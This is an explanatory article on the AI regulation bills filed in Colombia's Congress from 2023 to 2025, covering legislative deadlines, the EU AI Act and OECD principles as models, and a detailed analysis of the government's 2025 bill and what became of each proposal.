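# Colombia's bills to regulate artificial intelligence, 2023–2025, and what became of them

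## How a bill becomes law in Colombia, and the foreign models its drafters had

From 2023, members of Colombia's Congress filed a series of bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with Bill 059/2023S. In 2025 the government twice filed its own general bill, and both versions lapsed. A bill lapses, without being voted down, when a legal deadline passes before Congress has done what the rules require by that date. These deadlines explain much of what happened to the AI bills.

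Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives (Cámara). The letter at the end of a bill's number shows where its authors filed it, S for the Senate and C for the House. A bill that both chambers have handled carries two numbers.

### The path of an ordinary bill

Senators and representatives can file bills, alone or through their party groups, and so can the government, through its ministers. Law 5 of 1992, which contains Congress's rules of procedure, gives the same right to the high courts and a few other bodies, and to citizens if 5% of the electoral roll back the proposal. According to the annotated text of the law published by the Cancillería, Colombia's foreign ministry, the author submits the bill with a statement of reasons. The chamber's secretary has it printed in the official gazette, the *Gaceta del Congreso*, and the chamber's president sends it to a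 standing committee. Each chamber has a Sixth Committee, which covers communications, science and technology, and most AI bills went there. If no committee clearly covers a subject, the chamber's president picks the one with the closest remit.

The committee's board then names one or more of its members as rapporteurs. A rapporteur writes the committee report (*ponencia*), which proposes passing, changing or shelving the bill. Debate cannot start until the report is out, so the rapporteur and the board have a good deal of power over timing. The board sets a deadline for the report but can extend it. If a rapporteur misses the deadline, the board replaces them and the gazette prints their name, but these mild penalties don't move the bill forward.

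When several bills on one subject are pending at once, as happened with AI, the presidents of the committees or chambers can join them so that one rapporteur covers them all in one report. They can do this only before anyone has filed a report for the first debate. The Constitutional Court held in 2014 that joining bills is discretionary and that handling similar bills separately is not a procedural defect.

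An ordinary bill must then pass four debates, two in each chamber, according to *¿Sabes cómo se tramita un proyecto de ley orgánica u ordinaria* (2023), a guide from the anti-corruption group Transparencia por Colombia. Each debate is a formal stage of discussion and vote. The committee holds the first debate and the full chamber the second. The bill then crosses to the other chamber, where the corresponding committee holds the third and the full chamber the fourth. (The Constitution calls them the "first" and "second" debate in each chamber, which can be confusing.) If a committee votes a bill down, its author, the government or any committee member can appeal to the full chamber, which may send the bill to a different committee.

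The Constitution (Cancillería edition) also requires at least eight days between the committee debate and the debate in the full chamber, and at least fifteen between approval in one chamber and the start of debate in the other. No committee or chamber may vote on a bill unless its president announced the vote at an earlier session. If the two chambers approve different texts, a joint group with equal numbers from each tries to reconcile them, and both chambers vote on the result.

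The bill then goes to the government for signature. The government has six working days to object to a bill of up to twenty articles, ten for one of twenty-one to fifty, and twenty for anything longer. If it objects on policy grounds, an absolute majority in both chambers can override the objection. If it objects that the bill is unconstitutional and the chambers insist, the Constitutional Court decides.

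### Statutory bills

Some subjects need a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*), which ranks above ordinary laws. For AI, the relevant subject is the regulation of fundamental rights and of the procedures that protect them, which is why Colombia's general law on personal data, Law 1581 of 2012, is statutory. The Constitutional Court requires this form only for laws that regulate the core of a fundamental right, not for every law that affects one. Whether an AI bill needs it is therefore open to argument. A bill about research funding is plainly ordinary, but one that spells out what people may demand when an algorithm makes a decision about them is harder to classify.

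A statutory bill goes through the same four debates as an ordinary bill, but it needs an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, not just of those voting. Congress must approve it within a single legislative year, which runs from 20 July to 20 June. The Constitutional Court then reviews the text before the president signs it, and any citizen may argue before the Court for or against it.

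A bill needs its first committee vote by 17 May to finish all four debates by 20 June, assuming every later vote falls on the first day the rules allow. The compulsory pauses between debates are eight, fifteen and eight days, or thirty-one in total, and the Constitutional Court does not count the days of the debates toward them.

### The two deadlines in article 190

Ordinary bills have more time. Article 190 of Law 5, in the text published by Función Pública, the government's civil-service department, sets two deadlines.

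Under the first sentence, an ordinary bill that is unfinished at the end of one legislative year continues in the next, at the stage it had reached, if a committee of either chamber approved it in first debate. A bill without that approval on 20 June lapses. Under the second sentence, Congress may not consider any bill in more than two legislative years. A bill that passed its first debate in time therefore has one more legislative year to complete the remaining stages, and lapses on the following 20 June if it has not done so.

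Article 162 of the Constitution lets a bill carry over if it has "received" a first debate, while Law 5 is slightly stricter and requires that the bill was "approved" in one. The difference would matter for a bill that a committee discussed but never voted on. Transparencia por Colombia gives Law 5's stricter version as the rule.

The legislative year in which a bill is filed counts as the first of its two legislative years, however little of that year is left. A bill filed in late July therefore has eleven months to get through a committee, while one filed in May has a few weeks.

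An invented example may help. Suppose a senator files Bill 900/2023S, an ordinary bill, on 1 August 2023.

- The Senate's Sixth Committee has until 20 June 2024 to approve it. If the committee does nothing, the bill lapses that day.
- Suppose instead that the committee approves it on 5 June 2024. The bill survives, and from 20 July 2024 it waits for its second debate. It now has until 20 June 2025 to pass the other three.
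- The full Senate approves it on 15 October 2024 and the House's Sixth Committee on 20 May 2025. If the full House has not voted by 20 June 2025, the bill lapses with three of its four debates behind it.

The senator can file the same text again the next month, but it gets a new number and starts the process from the beginning. If the senator had first filed it on 10 May 2024, the first deadline would still have been 20 June 2024, less than six weeks later. If it had been a statutory bill, the committee's vote on 5 June 2024 would have come too late, because Congress would have had to finish passing the bill by 20 June.

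### What an urgency message does

Under article 163 of the Constitution and article 191 of Law 5, the president may ask for urgent treatment of any bill, and the chamber concerned must then decide on it within thirty days. The president can repeat the request at every stage. If the president insists, the bill goes to the top of the agenda, and the chamber or committee may take up nothing else until it has decided on the bill.

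A second effect saves more time. While the bill is still in committee, the government can request a joint first debate by the committees of both chambers, which still vote separately. This debate replaces the first and third debates. The fifteen-day pause between the chambers no longer applies, and the two full chambers can hold their debates at the same time. This reduces the compulsory waiting time from thirty-one days to eight.

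But the message only requires Congress to decide on the bill. Congress can still vote it down, so the government needs enough votes to pass it. Neither article sets a penalty for missing the thirty-day deadline or provides that the bill is then approved.

### The EU AI Act

Colombia's drafters could draw on foreign models for the content of an AI law. The most detailed was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the first Colombian bill appeared in 2023 and was adopted in 2024.

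The act is risk-based, meaning that its rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission describes four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | What the act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Social scoring |
| High | Allows it if makers and users meet strict duties | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters |
| Transparency | Requires disclosure | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
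| Minimal or none | Adds no rules | Spam filters |

Most AI systems used in the EU are in the bottom row. A system's level depends mainly on its purpose and much less on the technique inside it. For example, a program that sorts text into two piles can be used as a spam filter, but it is a high-risk system if the texts are job applications.

A system can count as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, in areas such as education, employment, migration and the courts, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build on, come under separate rules on transparency and copyright, with further duties for those that could pose systemic risks.

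The act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their own activity. The company that sells the CV-sorting software is the provider. Before the sale, it must assess and reduce the risks, train the system on good data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. The bank that buys the software to screen applicants is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties. The bank must follow the instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system has become dangerous, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

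Public bodies that deploy AI systems have extra duties. They may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that they must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, for instance by substantially modifying a system.

The act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, and in July 2026 the EU changed several of them. The timetable now looks like this:

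| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed sensitive purposes |
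| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two rows show the postponement. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. The high-risk chapter is central to the act and the obvious part for Colombia to borrow. But as of December 2026 no European company has had to comply with it, so people in Bogotá who argued that the European approach works, or that it stifles business, were relying on forecasts.

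A smaller part of the act is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where a company can test a new system before the ordinary rules fully apply. The 2026 changes open the sandboxes to more companies and add one at EU level.

### The OECD AI Principles and Colombia's own AI policy

The other model is much shorter and far less demanding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under five of them, trustworthy AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, fairness and privacy; be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results; be robust and safe; and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations to governments cover research funding, data and computing infrastructure, policies that leave room for experiment, worker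 training, and international cooperation.

The principles are an OECD recommendation, which countries adhere to as a political commitment that is not legally binding. Colombia adhered in May 2019, about a year before it became a member of the OECD. The principles give drafters a vocabulary, a list of aims, and a definition of an AI system that the EU act follows closely. A bill still has to specify who must do what, by when, and what happens to those who don't comply.

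In February 2025 the government's planning council, the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), issued Colombia's national AI policy, CONPES 4144. It gives ministries and agencies a programme of work up to 2030 on matters such as ethics, data, research, skills and risk reduction. The policy can direct what public bodies do, but because Congress never voted on it, it cannot ban a use of AI or impose duties or fines on private companies.

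## The first bills, from members of Congress, 2023–2024

Senators Juan Diego Echavarría, a Liberal, and Juan Carlos Garcés, of the Party of the U, filed Bill 059/2023S in the opening weeks of the 2023–24 legislative year. Members of Congress had already proposed a House bill on AI in 2020, 021/2020C, which the thesis *La inteligencia artificial en Colombia* examines. But Bill 059 was the first in an unbroken series of AI bills that began in 2023.

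### What was in Bill 059/2023S

The bill had 32 articles, most of which directed the government to make policy and put no direct duty on companies. The drafters took their outline from the OECD. *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Botero Arcila, 2024), written for FEDe Colombia, a foundation that works on the rule of law, reviews the bill title by title. Separate titles covered inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; security and robustness; and liability for damage. Apart from the last, which the OECD calls accountability, these are almost word for word the headings of the OECD's principles as adopted in 2019. The senators added principles of their own, including human authority, safe design and the "prevalence of human intelligence".

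These bills took their definition of AI from the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, which calls it a scientific discipline concerned with creating computer programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. This definition is poorly suited to a law, which has to identify the systems it applies to, because nobody can register or inspect a discipline.

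A few articles imposed firm duties. Anyone responsible for using, developing or implementing AI would have had to register AI developments, with MinCiencias according to the law firm OlarteMoure's summary, *AI legislation in Colombia* (2023). Article 31 also required a code of ethics that set out who would be responsible for any damage. The code had to go to a new commission on data processing and AI, made up of ministers, the inspector general (*procurador*), the head of the national planning department and someone from an accredited university. The commission would draft the technical rules and endorse institutions' requests to develop or use AI.

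The bill would have given the commission, a handful of senior officials, a lot of work. Read literally, article 31 would have obliged every company that used AI to send the commission a code of ethics. Senator Gustavo Moreno, the bill's rapporteur, told the Senate's Sixth Committee that about a quarter of Colombian companies already used AI.

Moreno argued that anyone using AI handles Colombians' personal data, so the commission would bring that handling under legal rules. It is less clear how far the bill protected intellectual property. OlarteMoure describes the bill as protecting it, but Senator Robert Daza complained in committee that the text was mostly about personal data and needed to go further to protect authors, artists and scientists. None of the amendments the committee then accepted addressed his complaint.

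### The vote in the Sixth Committee

The committee took up the bill on 14 November 2023, according to the minutes (Gaceta del Congreso, 2024). Moreno also chaired the committee, so he handed the chair to the vice-president before presenting his report, which recommended the text without changes.

Moreno argued for acting early partly because AI was spreading so fast and partly because of the local elections Colombia had just held, in which several senators said people had used AI to fake candidates' voices. He said AI could not be "a ship adrift" and that its users needed clear legal limits. Senator Ana María Castañeda also warned of fraud and cyberattacks. Moreno cited figures on what companies gain from AI, such as lower costs and better customer service. Those figures show why companies adopt AI, but they have little bearing on whether a law is needed.

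The senators also cited foreign examples. Castañeda cited the executive order on AI that US President Joe Biden had signed in October, Daza mentioned Europe's advanced regulation, and Senator Sandra Jaimes quoted a Latin American declaration made in Santiago. Moreno said that Brazil, Mexico and Chile had already regulated AI, but all three still had bills before their legislatures and none had a general AI law.

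Nobody spoke against the bill. The committee accepted three amendments:

- Senator Pedro Flórez added the head of the competition and consumer authority and the president's adviser on digital transformation to the commission.
- A second amendment, which Jaimes had proposed, added the education minister.
- The third gave the commission the further job of evaluating the impact of AI developments.

Nine of the committee's thirteen senators voted, all in favour. They approved the 32 articles in a single vote, without having them read out.

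The discussion also showed that Congress already had several AI bills before it. Flórez said that he and other senators had one. Its rapporteur, Senator Sandra Ramírez, said she was holding back her report until the ministries had sent their opinions. She counted three AI bills and suggested joining them, but it was too late for 059 because Moreno had already filed his report. Senator Esteban Quintero said he had a similar bill, about AI and work, in another committee. The vice-president, Julio Elías, hoped that everyone would eventually combine their efforts in one bill, with penalties for misuse.

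Bill 059 then needed a second debate in the full Senate. It was still waiting for that debate in early 2024, according to a comparison of the pending bills by the law firm Pérez-Llorca. Because the committee had approved it, the bill had until 20 June 2025 to complete its remaining debates, but it did not. That same month the Gaceta del Congreso printed the *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (2025), the committee report on the government's own bill.

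### Disclosure and work: Bills 091 and 130

Two other Senate bills of 2023 were narrower. One, Bill 091/2023S, would have established a "duty of information" for the responsible use of AI, according to its title in a committee agenda in the Gaceta del Congreso (2024). According to Pérez-Llorca, it would have required any person or company using generative AI in economic or academic activity to state which type of AI they had used and for what purpose. It was the only one of the four 2023 bills to define generative AI, which it described as systems that create text, images, audio or synthetic data. It contained no bans, no new supervisor and no special penalties.

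Flórez's bill was probably Bill 091, since that bill was before the same committee and its report appeared in the gazette within weeks of Ramírez's explanation. The committee put it on an agenda again in 2024, but it did not become law.

Bill 130/2023S was Quintero's, and it went to the Seventh Committee, which handles labour. It had the same dictionary definition of AI as 059, but its rules were about employers. Public bodies and companies that use AI would have had to:

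- disclose the use of algorithms in hiring;
- keep evaluations of staff impartial, with human judgement prevailing;
- train their workers to use AI and to cope with automation;
- protect employees' and contractors' data.

Quintero's party, the right-wing Centro Democrático, put the proposal forward again in 2026. Its *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) argues that machines are much better at quantitative reasoning than at basic physical skills, so repetitive office jobs are going first and manual ones later.

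The first version got about as far as 059. It passed the Seventh Committee in early 2024, and Gaceta del Congreso's *Ponencia positiva para segundo debate Proyecto de Ley número 130 de 2023* (2024), dated 19 May, recommended that the full Senate approve it. The gazette did not print that report until 12 June, eight days before the end of the legislative year. Like 059, the bill lapsed on 20 June 2025.

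### Bill 200/2023C and the first risk levels

Bill 200/2023C, introduced by members of the House, was the most ambitious of the 2023 bills. It was meant to align the development and use of AI with human rights standards. It was the only one of the four bills with its own system of penalties, and the first to include European-style risk levels.

Bill 200 defined AI as techniques, programming systems, computers, physical machines and technological processes that pursue objectives set by humans, make predictions and recommendations, or take decisions. This part closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system. Defining AI as things that somebody builds or runs suits a law better than Bill 059's definition of AI as a field of study. But the last clause of Bill 200's definition added any task that requires intelligence, such as reasoning or learning, which removed most of the limits.

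The duties applied to any person, company or public body, Colombian or foreign, that designs, operates or implements an AI project for use in Colombia or aimed at its population. Each had to classify its project as having no, low, medium or high risk, adopt a manual or programme on risk and ethics, arrange internal or external audits, and check the project's effect on human rights. Pérez-Llorca also lists duties to publish the assessment of risks to fundamental rights, ask users for consent, register models, and find an equal or better job for any worker the system replaced.

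Like the EU AI Act, this scheme has four levels. The EU's legislators decided which uses are banned and which are high-risk, and attached different duties to each level. Under Bill 200, the developer or user would choose the level, guided by "international good practices", a safety evaluation and the likely effect on rights. Botero Arcila could not tell what followed from the choice, or whether all systems would have the same obligations.

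Under Bill 059, the bank that buys software to sort job applications would have to register the system and file a code of ethics. Under 091 it would have a duty only if the software was generative, and under 130 it would have to disclose that an algorithm was used in the selection. Under 200 the bank would have to rate the risk itself, publish an assessment, obtain consent and arrange an audit. On Botero Arcila's reading, a student who wrote a program to analyse data at home would have to do the same, since the bill did not exempt private use.

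Bill 200 also required an AI officer in organisations whose systems were for "public use", a term it left undefined, and provided for regulatory sandboxes and for transparency when the state uses AI. Botero Arcila liked the part about bias best. It distinguished "unfair" bias, where a model discriminates against a group without justification, from "fair" bias, where different results reflect a legitimate difference between groups or where someone has deliberately adjusted the data to correct unfair bias. A ban on all unequal results would be unworkable because nearly every decision sorts people in some way.

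In early 2024 Bill 200 was still waiting for its first debate. It seems to have lapsed by the end of that legislative year, since a bill with nearly the same aims, 154/2024C, soon replaced it. The new bill was a statutory bill, as was fitting because it would have amended Law 1581, the statutory law on personal data. The House's First Committee, which deals with constitutional matters, held a hearing on it on 30 September 2024, recorded in Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública número 05 de 2024* (2024). The bill did not pass all four debates by 20 June 2025, the deadline it had to meet as a statutory bill.

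Another House bill, 005/2024C, was about "ethical and sustainable" AI. Bill numbers restart every 20 July, so its low number means it was filed at the start of the 2024–25 legislative year. It did not become law either.

| Bill | Sponsor | Core rule | Foreign model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 059/2023S | Senators Echavarría and Garcés | Register AI developments and file a code of ethics | OECD principles | Passed first debate; out of time in June 2025 |
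| 091/2023S | Probably Senator Flórez and others | Disclose the use of generative AI | None evident | Reached a committee report; did not become law |
| 130/2023S | Senator Quintero | Protect workers when employers use AI | None evident | Reached a report for second debate; out of time in June 2025 |
| 200/2023C | Members of the House | Classify each AI project by risk, assess and audit it | EU risk levels, OECD definition | Apparently lapsed in June 2024 |
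| 005/2024C | Members of the House | Promote "ethical and sustainable" AI | Not established | Did not become law |

### Too much law for a young sector?

Botero Arcila, who teaches law at Sciences Po in Paris, published her analysis in July 2024 and focused on what she considered the two main bills, 059 and 200. She thought both were well-intentioned but too broad and vague, and feared they would overburden an industry that was "still fragile".

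She argued that most uses of AI are harmless. A music recommendation or a program that improves a factory's output rarely threatens anyone's rights, yet both bills applied to them. Audits and impact assessments cost money, and in 2024 there were no settled international practices for carrying them out, so a company told to follow "good practices" could not be sure what would satisfy the law. She also found the bills' ethical principles redundant, because the Constitution of 1991 already protects dignity, equality and due process, and the courts have spent decades interpreting them.

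She was less critical of Bill 059 than of Bill 200. Bill 059 imposed few specific duties and left much of the detail to the executive, which she thought was more likely to have the technical expertise. But she found the new commission's functions too broad and warned that they could lead to over-regulation that caused legal confusion and discouraged many sectors from using AI.

She also relied on a finding by a working group, convened by Senator David Luna in April 2024, that Colombia had seen very few incidents involving AI. This is the weaker part of the case because, as she explains elsewhere in the same paper, AI systems are opaque and it is often hard to tell that illegal discrimination has happened, let alone why. A country that does not require AI systems to be disclosed or documented would record few incidents even if there were many. Researchers had by then counted more than 113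 AI systems in Colombia's public sector, so there were systems in which incidents could have occurred.

Her objection to the breadth of the bills is stronger and does not depend on the number of incidents. She proposed that Congress, with the executive, academics and civil society, first identify the sectors, such as justice, policing, education and health, where AI is likely to do serious harm to rights. In those sectors, developers and operators would have to document their systems and assess the risks, and a few uses might be banned. Elsewhere, companies would only have to tell consumers when they were using AI, while public bodies would also have to publish their reasons for adopting a system. Her proposal is closer to how the EU act works than Bill 200 was, even though the bill had four levels.

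The senators' worry about waiting was reasonable too, because faked voices had already been used in an election and a law takes at least months to pass. But 059 was poorly suited to that problem, because someone who fakes a candidate's voice to wreck a campaign is unlikely to register the project with MinCiencias.

### The narrow bill that became law

Lawmakers also put AI provisions into bills on other subjects. Pérez-Llorca mentions a new electoral code that would have given the national registry office a unit for data analytics and AI. Congress had passed the code by early 2024, but it still needed the Constitutional Court's approval. Bill 156/2023C, a proposed replacement for the data protection law, would have required companies that use AI to prioritise anonymising personal data and to assess the effect on privacy. The competition and consumer authority would have kept a list of prohibited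 AI technologies. The bill was awaiting its first debate at the time.

Jonathan Pulido Hernández, a Green Alliance senator, filed the bill that became law, Bill 225/2024S, on 21 February 2024. It amended article 296 of the Criminal Code, which punishes people who impersonate someone else for gain or to cause harm, by making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance. The committee justified the change in its report (Senado de la República, 2024) on the grounds that criminals were beginning to use the new technology and no earlier bill had dealt with impersonation using AI.

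The bill was filed in February, so it had only four months to pass its first debate, while 059 had nearly eleven. It met that deadline and the next one, and became Law 2502 on 28 July 2025. The law relies on an existing offence and on the prosecutors and judges who already deal with it, so Congress did not have to decide who would supervise AI or how to rank its risks. The law can increase the punishment of a person who clones a candidate's voice, but it puts no duty on the company whose software made the clone.

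## The government's bill of 2025 and what it took from the EU and the OECD

On 19 March 2025, science minister Yesenia Olaya and ICT minister Julián Molina presented a draft AI law to the senators and representatives who had their own AI bills. The draft had ten chapters and 35 articles. Molina said it brought together many of the proposals then before Congress and that working groups had reviewed all of them, according to Ámbito Jurídico's *MinTIC y MinCiencias socializaron borrador de proyecto de ley* (2025).

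The version the ministers filed in May probably borrows from earlier bills. It defines AI as a scientific discipline, much as Bill 059/2023S did. Bill 200/2023C already had four levels of risk and regulatory sandboxes, and Bill 130/2023S was about protecting workers when employers adopt AI.

### The sponsors

Olaya and Molina filed Bill 442/2025S on 7 May 2025. By then it had 37 articles. The text published by the science ministry, MinCiencias, as *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025) lists legislators from at least six parties under the ministers' names. The largest group came from the Historic Pact, the governing left-wing coalition. Others included Liberals, Conservatives, Greens and members of the Party of the U. Five of the six senators listed had taken part in the committee debate on Bill 059: Pedro Flórez, Sandra Ramírez, Sandra Jaimes, Robert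 Daza and Gustavo Moreno. The sixth was Sonia Bernal.

That bill lapsed in June, and on 28 July the ministers filed a new version, 043/2025S–324/2025C. Education minister Daniel Rojas joined them, along with nine senators and twenty representatives. The senators were Pedro Flórez, Alex Flórez, Ramírez, Bernal, Jaimes, Daza, Carlos Benavides, Carlos Julio González and Martha Peralta. The representatives included David Racero, Gabriel Becerra, Alirio Uribe, Olga Velásquez and Ciro Rodríguez. Moreno was no longer among the sponsors.

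The committee report of December 2025, Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para Primer Debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025), shows the July text beside the rapporteurs' proposed changes. The rapporteurs were Representative Gerson Montaño and Pedro Flórez, who had himself sponsored the bill.

### What changed between May and July

The May text's four risk levels (prohibited, high, limited and low) had labels close to the EU's, but their contents were mostly original. It prohibited systems that humans could not control or dismantle, systems meant to control a person's will, and systems that discriminated. It classed systems used for terrorism as high-risk rather than prohibited. The high-risk level also included any machine able to move or work partly on its own, which, read literally, covers robot vacuum cleaners. Systems with "consequences" for people's rights and obligations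 counted as limited risk, although most of the high-risk systems have such consequences too.

In July, by contrast, the ministers renamed the top level "critical risk" and made it less strict, but the uses they listed under the levels were very close to the EU's.

They also changed who decides and what happens after a breach:

- In May, MinCiencias would have placed each individual system in a level. In July, it would draw up a list of high-risk uses after a public consultation.
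- In May, MinCiencias could order the suspension or blocking of a prohibited system. In July it could only recommend changes or add requirements, and other authorities would have to do the suspending.
- In May, breaking the rules was an infraction straight away. In July it became one only if the offender carried on without good reason after a warning or official guidance.

Most of these changes favoured companies, as did the new title, which added "competitive and innovative" to "ethical and responsible". But the July text also applied to more foreign companies and required developers to have the owner's consent or another valid legal basis before using protected works.

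### Scope and levels of risk

Under Article 2, the July text applies to any person, company or public body involved at any stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, if the system has a link to Colombia. A system has such a link if it is developed or used in Colombia; has legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people there; uses data, works or other information from people or organisations based there; or depends on databases or services supplied from there.

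The third link is so broad that the law would cover a language model trained on Colombian newspapers even if nobody in Colombia used it.

Article 5 then sets the four levels.

| Level | Uses named in article 5 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Subliminal manipulation, or exploiting vulnerable groups, where serious harm could follow; harmful social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification in public places by authorities, except in urgent cases with a court order | No general use, but research and pilots can be allowed under strict conditions |
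| High | Product safety, critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement, justice and democratic processes, other remote biometric identification | Conformity assessment, risk management, transparency and human oversight before sale or use |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine, or label the content |
| Minimal or none | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

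In December the rapporteurs did not amend article 5, so the change from "prohibited" to "critical" dates from July. But they and the ministers overlooked some of the old vocabulary in the article on infractions, which still penalises anyone who operates a system of "unacceptable risk", a level that article 5 no longer contains.

According to the government's summary, MinCiencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley*, critical systems would face a prior review "without anticipated prohibition". But Article 5 of the bill prohibits them for general use, with exceptions.

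### Impact assessments and the new authority

Article 6 requires whoever deploys a high-risk system to assess its impact before putting it into use, after any substantial change, and at least once a year. The assessment must describe the system and its purpose, the risks (including discrimination) and the measures against them, the quality and representativeness of the data, and the system's accuracy, transparency and arrangements for human oversight. Article 6 exempts all other systems, but article 10 requires a prior impact assessment for AI in public administration without limiting it to high-risk systems, so the two articles conflict on systems such as a ministry's simple chatbot.

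Article 7 makes MinCiencias the National Authority for AI. The ministry would set guidelines and technical standards, and would have two years to write the detailed rules for the four levels. Article 7 also lets it issue binding opinions on how risky a system is. But article 35 describes the ministry's technical opinions to other regulators as non-binding, so MinCiencias and a regulator could have disagreed about whether the regulator had to follow its opinion.

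Two other bodies would have an advisory role. The intersectoral committee in article 8 would bring together MinCiencias, six other ministries, the national planning department, and two representatives each from universities, business and civil society. It would meet at least twice a year and report to Congress, but its guidelines would not be binding. Article 11 creates a council of experts and leaves its functions and membership to later regulation. The rapporteurs added that its members would be unpaid.

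### Sandboxes, schools and jobs

Article 13 provides for sandboxes under a technical committee coordinated by MinCiencias. Each test needs a plan that sets out its objectives, safeguards and evaluation criteria. Under article 14, developers who harm someone during a test are liable only if they broke the plan. This makes the sandbox attractive to developers, but a person harmed by a test that followed the plan may get no compensation from them.

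In July the bill said developers "could" test high-risk systems in the sandbox. The rapporteurs made testing compulsory by changing that verb. In their comment on the change, they wrote only that the article "is not regulatory", which does not explain why every high-risk system in the country should go through a committee that did not yet exist.

Six articles deal with education. They cover data science, computational thinking and digital ethics in schools; technical courses at SENA (the national training service); specialised university programmes; and AI content in degrees such as law and medicine. The rapporteurs made several of these duties optional.

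Article 27 would require employers whose AI could displace staff or substantially change their jobs to adopt plans for retraining or redeployment. The labour ministry would monitor them. Bill 200 had gone further, requiring an equal or better job for anyone a system replaced. The rapporteurs kept the duty to train or redeploy but asked the labour ministry to define a "substantial" change, because almost any new software changes someone's job.

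### Who can punish, and for what

Penalties under article 34 start with a request to improve and a written warning. The authorities can then impose fines of up to 3,000 monthly minimum wages, roughly a million US dollars in 2025, and repeat them while the breach continues. They can also suspend a system for up to two years or close it down, and block access to it from Colombia. These penalties apply only to private parties, while cases against public bodies go to the inspector general.

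The article gives these powers to "the competent authorities" without naming them. The clearest candidate is the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which regulates competition, consumer protection and personal data. But article 35 confirms the SIC's role only in those three fields, where other laws already give it powers, and a company could break the rules on impact assessment without breaking any of those laws.

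The rapporteurs deleted article 35, which removed the contradiction over MinCiencias's opinions but also the only article about supervision by the SIC. Their introduction still presents the SIC as the designated authority. They also deleted a requirement for the government to propose changes to the Criminal Code within a year. Congress had already changed that code once, through Law 2502 on impersonation.

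The bill provides less on civil liability than the government's publicity suggested. In a flyer on the May version, *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), MinTIC and MinCiencias promised public registers and guaranteed compensation for victims. Neither version of the bill sets up a register or a compensation scheme. Both define civil liability as a duty to repair damage but, apart from the sandbox rule, leave victims to seek compensation under ordinary law.

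### An example: forty employees and a foreign CV program

Suppose a US company develops and sells a program that ranks job applicants' CVs, and a firm in Cali with forty employees subscribes to it.

Article 2 covers both companies, because the Cali firm uses the program in Colombia and the program affects applicants there. Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas in article 5, but those areas are a reference for the list that MinCiencias has to draw up. Until the ministry publishes that list, the firm could argue that nobody has yet classified its program.

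Once the program is on the list, the duties divide like this:

- As developer, the US company answers for technical quality, robustness, reducing bias, and being open about the program's limits.
- As provider, it must make sure the program complies with the law before anyone uses it, and give clear information on its intended use.
- As deployer, the Cali firm answers for configuring, operating and supervising the program, and must carry out the yearly impact assessment.

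The firm has trouble with the assessment, which has to analyse the quality of the data and the program's accuracy. The data is in the United States, the seller may regard it as a trade secret, and the July text does not expressly oblige the seller to hand it over.

It is uncertain what the applicants would learn under the bill. Deployers owe transparency to "users", whom article 4 defines as people who interact with a system and use it, and an applicant whose CV the program sorts does neither. The EU act is clearer and requires deployers to tell applicants.

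If the firm skips the assessment, MinCiencias can warn it and make binding recommendations. A competent authority would have to impose any fine, and MinCiencias would first have to coordinate the choice of that authority. The SIC can act if the firm mishandles applicants' personal data, and the labour ministry can check on retraining if the program replaces recruitment staff. The US company is harder to penalize because collecting a fine abroad is slow. The most effective threat is to block the program in Colombia, which would also stop the Cali firm from using it.

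### How much came from Europe and the OECD

When the government filed the bill in May, it cited the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Argentina and Chile as models, according to Ámbito Jurídico's *Gobierno nacional radicó el proyecto de ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). These models did not carry equal weight. The memorandum published by MinCiencias calls the EU act an important reference and goes through its four risk levels one by one, while the Argentine bill it cites is a package of tax breaks for software companies.

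The table compares the July text with the EU act and the OECD principles.

| Subject | EU or OECD text | July 2025 bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | OECD definition of 2019 | Nearly the same wording | Copied |
| Levels of risk | Four in the EU act | The same four, with the top one renamed | Copied |
| Banned uses | Eight EU bans, fixed in law | Three entries that MinCiencias can revise, with exceptions for research and pilots | Adapted |
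| High-risk areas | EU list, which includes migration | Similar list without migration | Adapted |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Mostly on EU providers | Impact assessment by every deployer | Adapted |
| General-purpose models | Separate EU rules | No separate rules | Left out |
| Register and logs | Required in the EU act | No equivalent | Left out |
| Principles | Five from the OECD | Sixteen, including technological sovereignty, local knowledge and free competition | Adapted and extended |
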